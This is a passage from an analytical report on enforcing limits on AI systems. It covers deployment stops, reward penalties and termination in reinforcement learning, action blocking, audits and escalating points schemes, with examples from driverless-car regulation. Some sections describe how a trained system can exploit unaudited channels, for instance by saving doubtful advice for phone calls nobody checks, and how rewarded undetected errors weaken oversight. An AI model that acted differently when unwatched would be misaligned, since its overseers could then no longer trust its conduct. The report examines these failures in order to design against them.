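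Using a stop once may also make the next threat more credible. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners. But because no limit had been published, companies learned mainly to consult the government before a release. They also saw the government begin to relax the order after two weeks, which may make threats of a much longer stop less convincing.

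### What people do when a stop is near

Publishing a trigger shows operators what to avoid, but it can also change behaviour as the trigger approaches. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers that halt trading after prices move by a set percentage, to give investors time to think. China introduced one in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both levels on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule. On January 7 it fell through both within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

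After the 5% halt, anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry, because a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. Their selling could push the index's fall to 7%, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can raise volatility and make a halt more likely as the price nears the threshold. China's experience fits the model but doesn't prove it, because investors also expected a ban on share sales by large shareholders to expire that week.

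American exchanges set their thresholds further apart, halting trading at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 they halted trading four times at 7%, and the market did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. Exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the halts concluded that they had worked as intended. The wider gap may have helped, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

Customers of an AI system might create a similar rush by submitting as much work as possible if they know that one more violation will halt the service. A busier system will usually commit more violations. The operator, by contrast, may slow the system down, as the enforcer wants, or hide the next violation. An enforcer can reduce the rush by limiting the system's workload in steps before halting it. A surprise stop avoids the rush but leaves customers no time to arrange a substitute, as happened to Fable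 5's users.

### What to decide before the first alarm

Scope comes first because it determines who loses the service. An enforcer can stop one capability, service to one group of users or one region, or the whole system.

| What stops | What the operator must be able to do | Who loses service | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability | recognise the relevant requests | users who make such requests, including harmless ones | the new filter on Fable 5 |
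| One group of users | verify who belongs to it | that group | Mythos 5's return to listed organisations only |
| One region | locate its users | everyone there | Italy's block on ChatGPT |
| Whole system | switch it off | everyone | both models from June 12 |

The enforcer should choose the narrowest stop that contains the fault and that the operator can carry out. An operator that can't tell one group of users from the rest has to cut off everyone to obey an order against that group, so the enforcer should require operators to build and test controls for narrower stops before they deploy the system. Staff needed for the repair should keep their access. California can already restrict a driverless-car permit without suspending it, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act provides for a range of orders.

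A stop can end on a fixed date or when the operator meets a condition. With a fixed date, the operator knows what a violation will cost, but the system may restart with the fault still in it. A condition gives the operator a reason to repair the fault quickly, but the cost then also depends on how fast the enforcer verifies the repair. If the repair takes three days and verification another ten, the stop costs the operator in the example about $371,000, including $286,000 for the wait for verification. A deadline for verification would limit that cost. The rule also needs a way to end a stop caused by a false alarm, since an operator can't repair a fault that doesn't exist.

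The condition for ending a stop must be possible to meet. Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so an enforcer that demanded perfect safeguards would in effect impose a permanent stop. The enforcer could instead require that the filter fail less than 1% of the time. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts with the reported bypass and the filter blocks them all, the enforcer can be about 95% confident that the filter meets that standard for this bypass, but the result wouldn't cover a new one.

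Someone other than the operator should check the repair, because the operator earns nothing until it passes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. An outside laboratory would have been more independent of both sides, but it would have needed access to the model and perhaps to classified evidence.

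Running an older or more restricted version during the stop reduces customers' losses, provided that version doesn't share the fault, but it also reduces the operator's. If the operator keeps 70% of its earnings, a one-week stop costs it only $60,000, or $12,000 on average at a detection probability of 0.2. That barely deters the minor violation and doesn't deter the grave one. To restore the original average loss of $40,000, the enforcer would have to make the stop more than three times as long or add a fine.

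An appeal has to be quick to be of much use. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion filed its suit on June 23 and had dropped it by July 7. That case therefore never settled whether the order was lawful. If a reviewer could identify every false alarm by the third day of a two-week stop, a compliant operator's service would be down about 2% of the time instead of 9%.

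Maldonado would go further and give the company written notice and a set period to repair the fault before any stop, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm the system may do in the meantime. In the running example, a stop costs society $300,000 a week, or about $43,000 a day. If the suspected fault would do $30,000 of harm a day, letting the service run during the repair costs less than stopping it, even if the alarm is certainly true. If the fault would do $500,000 of harm a day, the enforcer should stop the system before investigating if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds about 9%.

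## Build the limit into the AI system itself

The stops and penalties described so far fall on the operator, but engineers can also build them into the software. During training, they can end a run or subtract points whenever the system violates the limit. After training, they can add a program that blocks the forbidden action. The size of a penalty, its delay and the chance of detection matter here as they do for fines, and some of the formulas are nearly the same.

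### How a fine reaches the software

Fining an operator does not change its software, so a system that skipped a check will skip it again until someone changes the software.

The operator can retrain the system, install a program that stops if the check is missing, or add an instruction to the system's prompt. Adding an instruction takes the least effort but is the least reliable. Besanson ranks the places to put a limit from weakest to strongest: written instructions to a language model, code that plans the agent's steps (though the agent may find a way around it), a tool that rejects forbidden requests, and a control outside the agent's own process, such as a network gateway.

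An operator that retrains its system will also tend to base the training penalty on the fine it expects to pay, so a fine that is too low to deter the operator is also too low to deter the system. If skipping the check saves $10,000 and the detection probability is 0.2, an operator that only wants to minimise its own costs would turn a $30,000 fine into a training penalty worth $6,000, and the system would learn to skip the check.

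Even a large enough fine works slowly, because the old version of the system keeps running until the operator replaces it. A system that handles a thousand cases an hour will handle 336,000 in the two weeks it might take to retrain it. Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

### What an early ending teaches

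Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and a reward function written by the designer returns a number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. A run from start to finish is an *episode*.

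A designer can respond to a violation by terminating the episode, which is the training equivalent of a permanent stop, or by subtracting a penalty and letting the episode continue. When the episode is terminated, the agent loses the reward it would have received in the remaining steps. At one point per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless episode is worth 100 points, so termination is a severe loss. But designers often subtract points for every step so that the agent finishes quickly, and then the agent avoids further deductions if the episode ends early.

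*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an agent has to reach a goal and loses 1 point for each move. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state, where the episode ends. The other leads to an intermediate state, one move from the goal. The agent loses 1 point on the unsafe route and 2 on the safe route, so the best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state. Raising the penalty for entering the unsafe state from 1 point to more than 2 makes the safe route better.

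The penalty has to be larger if the safe route is unreliable. Suppose the last move to the goal succeeds only one time in four. The agent then needs four attempts on average and loses 5 points on the safe route, so the penalty has to exceed 5.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also give a general formula. If all ordinary rewards lie between *R*_min and *R*_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be lower than

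(*R*_min − *R*_max) × *D* / *C*

where *D* is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends. *C*, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference that the choice between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely. In the example *D* is 2 and *C* is 1, which gives −2. If the choice of policy changed that chance by only ten percentage points, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. An enforcer has to multiply a fine in the same way when a violation barely raises the chance of an alarm.

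The formula can give a larger penalty than safety requires, since a smaller one also produced safe policies in some settings when tested on the same example. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slow learning, which is a reason not to ignore the formula and choose an enormous number. They tested this in a grid where the agent had to avoid lava and a quarter of its moves were random. In their method, the program sets the penalty during training, using the highest and lowest of its estimated returns.

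### Violations that come long after the action

An action can make a violation inevitable well before it happens. For example, a car that is going too fast to stop in time will hit a pedestrian even if it brakes. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large a penalty has to be in such cases.

Let the reward at each ordinary step lie between *r*_max and *r*_min, and let *H* be the most steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the unsafe state. Once the agent reaches that state it stays there and loses *C* at every step. (This *C* is a charge and has nothing to do with controllability.) After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect *r*_max for *H* steps and then lose *C* forever, which is worth

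*r*_max × (1 − γ^*H*) / (1 − γ) − *C* × γ^*H* / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, it can stay safe and collect at least *r*_min forever, which is worth *r*_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for *C* gives

*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min) / γ^*H* − *r*_max

The table shows the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column gives the equivalent single penalty for entering the unsafe state, which is the charge divided by 1 − γ.

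| Steps from the action to the unsafe state | Charge per step must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

The agent could earn at most 100 points in an endless safe run, so a penalty delayed by 500 steps has to be about 150 times that total. The same arithmetic applies if the violation happens at once but the penalty arrives only when somebody reports it. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a company that discounts at 10% a year, but an agent that takes one step a second with γ = 0.99 discounts a penalty eight minutes away by about 99%.

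A designer can instead raise γ. With γ at 0.999, the penalty for a delay of 500 steps falls from 151 to 0.65, though an agent that must consider such distant rewards is usually harder to train.

The bound compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough. It also assumes that each action has only one possible result. Thomas and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to run without falling over. When the robots looked ten steps ahead, they performed about as well as those trained by several other safety methods and committed far fewer violations. But the agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, and its prediction errors compound with every step. The method is therefore poorly suited to an AI adviser whose bad answer does harm months later.

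### Termination in proportion to the violation

Ending an episode at the first violation can also prevent an agent from learning anything. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *CaT* when they trained a four-legged robot to walk under more than 60 limits, including limits on the torque at each joint and the force of each footfall. An untrained robot always violates some of them, so if any violation ends the episode, the robot never earns a reward and can't discover which movements are better.

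Their solution was to make the probability of termination depend on the size of the violation:

δ = *p*_max × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

If the robot violates several limits at once, the largest δ applies. The simulated robot keeps moving, but all its later rewards are multiplied by 1 − δ. If *p*_max is 0.25 and the violation is half as large as the largest recent one, δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future rewards, so it can still gain by correcting its movement. The researchers set *p*_max to 1 for collisions and hard footfalls. For the other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore early and had to comply more strictly later.

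They compared this method with termination at any violation, with a stricter version of their own that set *p*_max to 1 for every limit, and with a method based on penalties, all in simulation on flat ground:

| Training method | Total reward | Share of time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Termination at any violation | 0 | no figure |
| Termination in proportion to the violation, with *p*_max at 1 for every limit | 0 | no figure |
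| Penalties | 593.2 | 8% |
| Termination in proportion to the violation, with *p*_max lower for most limits | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The comparison with penalties is weak evidence because it uses four training runs per method and the researchers' own version of the penalty method, which they had to modify to make it work. The failure of the two stricter methods is clearer, but it may not happen with every system. For example, a language model that already complies most of the time before this kind of training would still earn rewards in most episodes.

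On the real robot, the trained policy got over four kinds of obstacle in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Walking sideways up stairs, it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts, often because the robot did not start. Chane-Sane and colleagues then made the walking task a limit too, so that standing still also counted as a violation. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85%, but time above the torque limit rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. An operator that drops a useful feature to avoid a stop makes the same trade as the robot that stood still.

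The approach is still in use. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper on capturing and detumbling targets, uses the same kind of termination to train its controller.

These terminations and penalties exist only during training. Once in use, the robot follows the policy it has learned, and nothing happens to it when it exceeds a limit unless the operator continues training it.

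### Rare and profitable violations

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether a finite penalty can guarantee that an agent never violates a limit. Overman and Bayati (2025) prove in *The Oversight Game* that it can under certain conditions, but Besanson's two-action example seems to show that it can't.

In Overman and Bayati's game, an agent chooses at each step whether to act or to ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or to oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent has asked, so the penalty for unsafe actions has to train the agent to ask. Both players receive the same reward, which falls by λ for each unsafe action, by *c*_ask whenever the agent asks, and by *c*_over whenever the human oversees.

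The proof assumes that every unsafe policy has at least a probability η of leading to a violation. A safe policy costs at most (*c*_ask + *c*_over) / (1 − γ), the price of asking and overseeing at every step forever. An unsafe policy costs at least λ × η on average. The best policy is therefore safe if

λ > (*c*_ask + *c*_over) / ((1 − γ) × η)

If asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 0.1 and γ is 0.99, λ must exceed 20/η. This threshold is 40 if every unsafe policy has at least a 50% chance of leading to a violation, and 2,000 if the smallest such chance is 1%.

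The proof has a gap because it counts a violation at full weight whenever it happens, although the game discounts later steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight. The theorem therefore needs either a discounted probability for η or a limit on the delay, like the *H* in the bound by Thomas and colleagues.

In a test with these costs and a penalty of 50, the researchers trained an agent, then added lava to the grid it had to cross. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of further training. Overman and Bayati also converted 144 office and household tasks into games for language models. In one, a user asks an AI assistant to let party guests in through a smart lock but doesn't specify for how long, and it's unclear which emails count as invitations. An assistant that never asks earns −32 points on average, one that asks at every step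 earns about −18, and one that asks only at the two risky steps earns about 21. An agent can thus learn from the penalty when to ask as well as what to avoid. But a second language model played the human in these tests, so they don't show how well real supervisors would perform that role.

Besanson's example has one decision. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns *G*, unless it leads to a violation, which happens with probability ε and costs *M*. The risky action is better on average if

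(1 − ε) × *G* − ε × *M* > 0, that is, if ε < *G* / (*G* + *M*)

Suppose a shortcut saves $10,000 unless it causes a violation. With a penalty of $990,000, the best policy takes the shortcut whenever its chance of causing a violation is below 1%. Raising the penalty to $9,990,000 only lowers that threshold to 0.1%.

Both results hold because they start from different assumptions. Besanson shows that for any fixed penalty, a violation can be rare enough that the penalty fails to prevent it, whereas Overman and Bayati fix the smallest nonzero chance of a violation and then choose a penalty large enough for it. In the example, a penalty above $990,000 is enough if the designer knows that no shortcut has a violation risk between zero and 1%, but no penalty is enough for every case if the risk could be arbitrarily small.

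Overman and Bayati's condition needs to hold only for fixed policies, and a finite game has a finite number of those. This is enough even for an agent that randomises and takes an unsafe action only one time in a billion, because the average return of a randomised policy lies between the returns of the fixed policies it mixes. If every unsafe fixed policy is worse than a safe one, adding a small chance of following an unsafe policy can only lower the return.

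The designer rarely knows the smallest risk. If it is one in a million, the penalty for the $10,000 shortcut has to be about $10 billion, and the agent may never encounter that penalty during training. A training run that takes the shortcut 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of containing no violation. Besanson adds that extreme penalties make the reward signal numerically hard to learn from.

The alternative is to forbid every policy that has any chance of a violation, regardless of what it would earn. Taken literally, this is too strict for most systems. A driverless taxi has some small chance of passing a school bus illegally on almost any route, so it would have to stay parked. Designers usually permit a small probability of violation instead, as Chane-Sane and colleagues do in their definition of the problem. If a violation is sometimes worth the risk, the counterexample doesn't show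 a defect. When the harm and the penalty are both $30,000, the agent takes the shortcut if the chance of a violation is below 25%, which is also when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm.

### Blocking the action instead

An action block doesn't depend on what the agent learned. Besanson compared one with four simpler arrangements in a simulated purchasing department. Each run contained 1,000 orders. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and purchasing was supposed to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. The agent was rewarded for the total amount it spent, which put it in conflict with all three limits. The table gives averages over 50 runs with different random numbers.

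| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | Times over the spending threshold | New suppliers without review | Cases referred to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's output | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| Besanson's design | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

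Besanson's design and two of the simpler designs let through no large orders without approval. All three check the order before placing it. Besanson's design also exceeded the spending threshold 89.5% less often than the general policy engine. Besanson attributes this to a single rule that delays further orders once spending passes the threshold, and expects that the policy engine would do about as well with the same rule. The results therefore support checking before the action and specifying a response for each limit, whichever software does it.

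Blocking also takes staff time. At six minutes per case, the 160 referrals amount to 16 hours of work for every 1,000 orders.

Further runs introduced errors. When the tests missed 10% of violations and the enforcement program failed 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval, far fewer than the 26.8 under an audit afterwards. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result, since the chance that at least one of the two fails is 14.5%, and 14.5% of 26.8 is 3.9.

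Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on enforcement errors rather than on the number of opportunities for violations. But the runs vary only the errors, so they can't show that the number of opportunities doesn't matter. At the same error rates, twice as many large orders would presumably cause twice as many violations. An operator that expands its service tenfold would then have to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of violations constant.

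The simulation leaves out much of what makes blocking difficult. It draws orders at random, whereas a real agent under pressure to buy might learn to split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000 to stay below the threshold. The faulty tests miss violations but never block a lawful order. The processing delays are assumptions, and no outsider tries to trick the agent with misleading text. Besanson acknowledges that the results may not carry over to real purchasing, let alone to medicine or customer service. Before relying on a block, an operator could run it alongside an existing system without giving it control, and count how often it would block a lawful action or allow a violation.

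### What an agent learns from detected violations alone

A designer can only penalise violations that someone detects. Agarwal and colleagues model one program that answers questions and another that audits some of the answers. In their model, an unaudited wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one. If wrong answers are also easier to produce or more persuasive, training makes them more likely each time one escapes an audit. An undetected violation is therefore worse for training than a missing data point, because the program gets rewarded for it.

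Random audits can correct this if the designer multiplies the reward gap between good answers and detected bad ones, as an enforcer multiplies a fine.

Multiplying the penalty, by any amount, doesn't help if the AI system can tell which cases nobody audits. Suppose auditors check an AI adviser's written advice but never its phone calls. Penalties for bad written advice give the system no reason to be careful on the phone, and may even teach it to save doubtful advice for calls. The operator could audit at random across everything the system does, or train it on simulated cases in which the designer knows where every violation is. Simulated cases help only to the extent that they resemble real ones and the system can't tell the two apart.

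Larger penalties can also reduce the number of audits if the auditor also learns from rewards. Suppose the auditing program earns 1 point for catching a bad answer, loses 0.2 for every audit and loses 0.6 for flagging a good answer. Auditing then earns points on average only if fewer than half of the answers are good. If a larger penalty improves the answers beyond that point, the auditor stops checking, and bad answers become rewarding again. At the balance point of the model, half of the answers are bad however large the penalty is, and doubling the penalty gap only halves the rate of audits.

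Agarwal and colleagues show that training doesn't settle reliably at this balance point, so they use a third program that keeps adjusting the rewards of the other two. In experiments with a small language model, this method reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. When they trained the answering program without an auditor, it ended up declining almost every question.

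An operator can avoid much of the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance, so that it doesn't fall when violations become rare. The operator then has to run many audits that find nothing, but those audits keep the penalty effective.

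## Combine penalties and stops in an escalating scheme

Even a system built to respect a limit will sometimes violate it. The enforcer can penalize the operator for the first violations and stop the system only if they accumulate.

Fines that never escalate can become a routine expense. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 4,178 tickets for illegal parking in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 17, 2026, and paid $957,008 for them, or about $115 each. In 2024 it received 589, at about $110 each, according to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* The fleet was growing, so the cars may not have parked any worse, but the average fine barely rose as the tickets accumulated.

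If one violation in five is detected, a fine capped at $40,000 costs the operator in the running example an average of $8,000 per violation, less than the $10,000 the operator gains from it. An additional rule could halt the system for one week after a third detection within ten weeks. Accidents and false alarms give even a careful operator a 5% chance of a detection each week. The table shows the average cost of a deliberate violation with this rule added, when all ten weeks remain.

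| Detections already on record | Chance of a stop if the operator is careful from now on | Expected cost of one more violation, from the stop alone | With the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | 9% | $12,600 | $20,600 |
| 2 | 40% | $24,000 | $32,000 |

Neither the fine nor the threat of a stop would deter the first violation on its own, but together they do. A stop after every detection would raise the deterrent to $40,000, but it would also halt a careful operator about once every 20 weeks. Stopping an operator only after three detections also separates good operators from bad ones more reliably. Over ten weeks, the careful operator has a 1% chance of a stop, while one that violates the limit every week has a 44% chance.

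If the whole count resets to zero at the end of the ten weeks, the threat fades as that date approaches, because the operator is unlikely to reach three detections before the reset. The enforcer can avoid this by letting each detection expire ten weeks after its own date.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, draw such a scheme as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, through persuasion. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate, and moves back down when it does. A company that expects this has a reason to cooperate early, while the sanctions are still mild.

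The most severe measure in the pyramid matters even if the regulator rarely uses it, because it gives companies a reason to take the milder ones seriously. But a regulator that has only the most severe measure is in a weak position, because companies doubt that it will use it.

In August 2023, Cruise's taxis blocked emergency responders in California, and one collided with a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the department could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet instead. The threat of suspension presumably helped in the negotiation, but the department needed Cruise's agreement for anything milder than suspension.

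The main objection to the pyramid is that the harm may be done before the regulator reaches its upper levels. If the first detection brings only a warning and the enforcer detects one violation in five, the operator in the running example can expect to have committed five violations by the time it gets that warning, gaining $50,000 and doing $150,000 of harm to others. A second warning doubles both figures. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that regulators may have to go straight to the upper levels when the risk is catastrophic. It adds that a company's response can depend on its culture and its competitors as much as on the regulator, in which case moving up a level may have little effect.

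### Watching past violators more closely

Escalation can also apply to inspections. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, Harrington (1988) tried to explain why American companies mostly complied with pollution rules although inspections were infrequent and fines were small and rare. In his model, the regulator divides companies into two groups and inspects one more often than the other. A company that fails an inspection moves to the group inspected more often, and it can return to the other group after passing an inspection.

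Suppose the operator in the running example can skip its check once a week, an audit always finds that week's violation, and the fine is $40,000. If each operator has a 20% chance of being audited each week, a violation costs $8,000 on average, and the operator commits one every week. Suppose the enforcer then cuts the chance to 5% for operators with a good record and keeps it at 20% for the watched group.

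While it has a good record, the operator violates the limit and nets $8,000 a week until an audit catches it, after 20 weeks on average. In the watched group, violating would still net it $2,000 a week, but it complies so that it can pass an audit, after five weeks on average, and return to the more profitable group. This is Harrington's "leverage", where the operator obeys while watched even though obeying costs it more than the expected fine. The enforcer now carries out 60% fewer audits and gets compliance in one week out of five, instead of none.

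The weakness is that the operator still violates the limit in the other four weeks. The only burden of being watched is having to comply, which an operator that always complied would bear all the time. The enforcer can correct this by making it unpleasant to be in the watched group, even for operators that comply.

Suppose the enforcer restricts watched operators to part of their service, which costs the operator in this example $40,000 a week. Failing an audit then costs it the $40,000 fine plus about $200,000 in lost earnings. At a 5% chance of an audit, the expected penalty is $12,000 per violation, which is enough to make the operator comply from the start. However, an audit that wrongly fails a compliant operator now also costs it $240,000, so this restriction should require better evidence than a fine does.

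### Driving licences with points

Many countries already combine fines with an eventual stop to enforce traffic rules. A driver who breaks a rule pays a fine and receives points, or loses some from an initial stock. A driver who reaches the threshold loses their licence for a time.

Bourgeon and Picard (2007), in *Point-Record Driving Licence and Road Safety*, model a driver who weighs the effort of driving carefully against the risk of a conviction. Each conviction removes points, the driver loses the licence when the points run out, and a long enough period without a conviction restores them. With fewer points left, the next offence is more likely to lead to a suspension, so the driver has more reason to take care. The incentive also grows in the table for the running example, where a violation costs $11,000 with a clean record and $32,000 after two detections.

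Their model also includes reckless drivers, who don't respond to incentives. Points can't make them careful, but they do identify them and take them off the road. The equivalent AI operator would be a company that doesn't know how to repair its system or doesn't try. The scheme has to allow such a company several violations before stopping its system.

Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, tested these ideas by following about 40,000 licence holders in Quebec between 1983 and 1996. The province suspended a licence when a driver accumulated 12 points, raised to 15 in 1990, and each point counted for two years. Careless drivers collect more points, which makes drivers with many points look worse even if the points have made them more careful. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that drivers became more careful as they accumulated points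 and came closer to losing their licence.

In December 1992 Quebec also began charging higher public car insurance premiums to drivers with more points. Traffic violations fell by 15%. The threat of suspension had already existed for years, so this is fairly direct evidence that a graded charge adds to the effect of an eventual stop. It doesn't show how many violations the threat of suspension itself deterred. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to AI operators, which react more slowly than drivers.

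### California's rules for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an escalating scheme for driverless cars on April 28, 2026, though the scheme has no points total. The table summarises the steps in the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Step | Grounds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance, from July 1, 2026 | a police officer observes an alleged traffic violation | the company sends it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others |
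| Request for information | a notice, another incident or a credible complaint | a reasonable time, or less if there may be an imminent hazard |
| Restriction on the fleet's size, area, roads or hours, or a requirement to have a person on board | a problem that doesn't call for full suspension | immediate if there is an imminent hazard |
| Suspension or revocation | among others, an unreasonable risk, misleading information or a failure to answer the DMV | 30 days' notice, or immediate for an imminent hazard or a misrepresentation about safety |

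The rules set no fine or other penalty for a notice, and the California State Assembly noted in June that it was unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. Matthew Raifman, a traffic researcher at UC Berkeley, told Popular Science that regulators will add up the notices and consider them when they decide on permits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the magazine that this "is not enforcement through money and points". The DMV says repeated or severe noncompliance may lead to the last two steps in the table, according to KTVU.

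No fixed number of notices leads to a restriction. This stops a company from calculating how many violations it can commit before it is restricted, but it also keeps the company from knowing the consequences of the next one. The rising value of good conduct in Bourgeon and Picard's model depends on drivers knowing how close they are to the threshold.

The DMV's count also depends partly on the companies. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has to send it to the DMV. The police don't have to send a copy themselves, and the Assembly found no clear way for them to check that the DMV received the notice. A company that withholds a notice risks losing its permit only if someone discovers the omission.

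In more serious cases, the DMV can conduct its own investigation. It can ask for every incident of the same type, along with videos, the software version and the steps the company has taken to prevent a recurrence. A company that receives an immediate restriction or suspension can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The company can have a restriction lifted by submitting data that convince the DMV it has dealt with the problem.

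### Waymo on the freeway

On November 11, 2026, the DMV used its new power to impose restrictions and barred Waymo from California's freeways. The problem was several months old. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo voluntarily left the freeways in May after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned in July.

The repair evidently wasn't enough. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

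The DMV's order covers testing as well as passenger service, but only on freeways. Waymo can still run its taxis on surface streets, and it has more than 1,000 in Los Angeles alone, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Under the rules in force until April, the DMV could only have halted all the taxis or asked Waymo to withdraw from the freeways again. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no power.

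The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, not the number of notices, as its reason for the order, in a statement quoted in Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). It could skip the lower steps because the hazard was imminent. The order prevents further incursions on the freeway, but it is too recent to show whether the threat of suspension makes Waymo more careful elsewhere.

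The DMV can immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system, which may discourage companies from correcting faults openly. Such a suspension could affect a whole fleet, since each of the two recalls Waymo filed on one day around the beginning of December appears to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. A company that expects a recall to halt its whole service has a reason to put off filing one. The DMV could reduce that risk by announcing that it won't suspend vehicles if the company has already withdrawn them from the situations where the fault is dangerous, as Waymo did on the freeways.

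### A points schedule for two operators

An enforcer that wants a more predictable scheme could publish a points schedule. Suppose a minor violation in the running example counts for one point and a grave one for 12, and each point lapses after a year. The law still caps the fine at $40,000 per violation. At six points, the operator must cut its service by a fifth for four weeks, which costs it $160,000. At 12 points, the enforcer halts the system for two weeks, which costs the operator $400,000.

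Operator A commits minor violations throughout the year, and the enforcer detects one a month. Operator B commits a single grave violation, of a kind that people always notice.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| When it reaches 12 points | in the twelfth month | at once |
| Fines | $480,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the restriction | $160,000 | none |
| Cost of the stop | $400,000 | $400,000 |
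| Total cost | $1,040,000 | $440,000 |
| Harm from the violations detected | $360,000 | $500,000 |
| Likely harm from all violations | $1,800,000 | $500,000 |

At a detection probability of 0.2, Operator A's 12 detected violations imply about 60 in total. If these were deliberate, they gained it $600,000, and fines alone would have left it $120,000 ahead. The restriction and the stop turn that profit into a loss, so it seems fair that Operator A loses more than twice as much as Operator B.

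The lapse period determines whether Operator A ever reaches the stop. If points lapsed after six months, Operator A would never have more than six points, and the enforcer could only restrict its service. A longer period lets the enforcer stop an operator for persistent minor violations, but it also gives points from accidents and false alarms more time to add up.

The schedule still has a gap below the first threshold. An operator that stops violating the limit after its fifth detection will have committed about 25 violations. It gains $250,000, pays $200,000 in fines and causes $750,000 of harm, more than Operator B caused. The enforcer could close this gap by attaching a cost to every point. For example, each point could cut the service the operator may provide by half a percent until the point lapses, which would take five taxis off the road in a fleet of 1,000. Each point would then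 cost the operator $1,000 a week, or $52,000 over the year. Together with the fine, this brings the average cost of a violation to about $18,400.

Some violations should skip steps even if the operator has a clean record. Violations that cause grave harm or create an imminent hazard are candidates. So is concealment, because the scheme depends on an accurate count of violations. California suspended Cruise partly for concealment.

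### What to count

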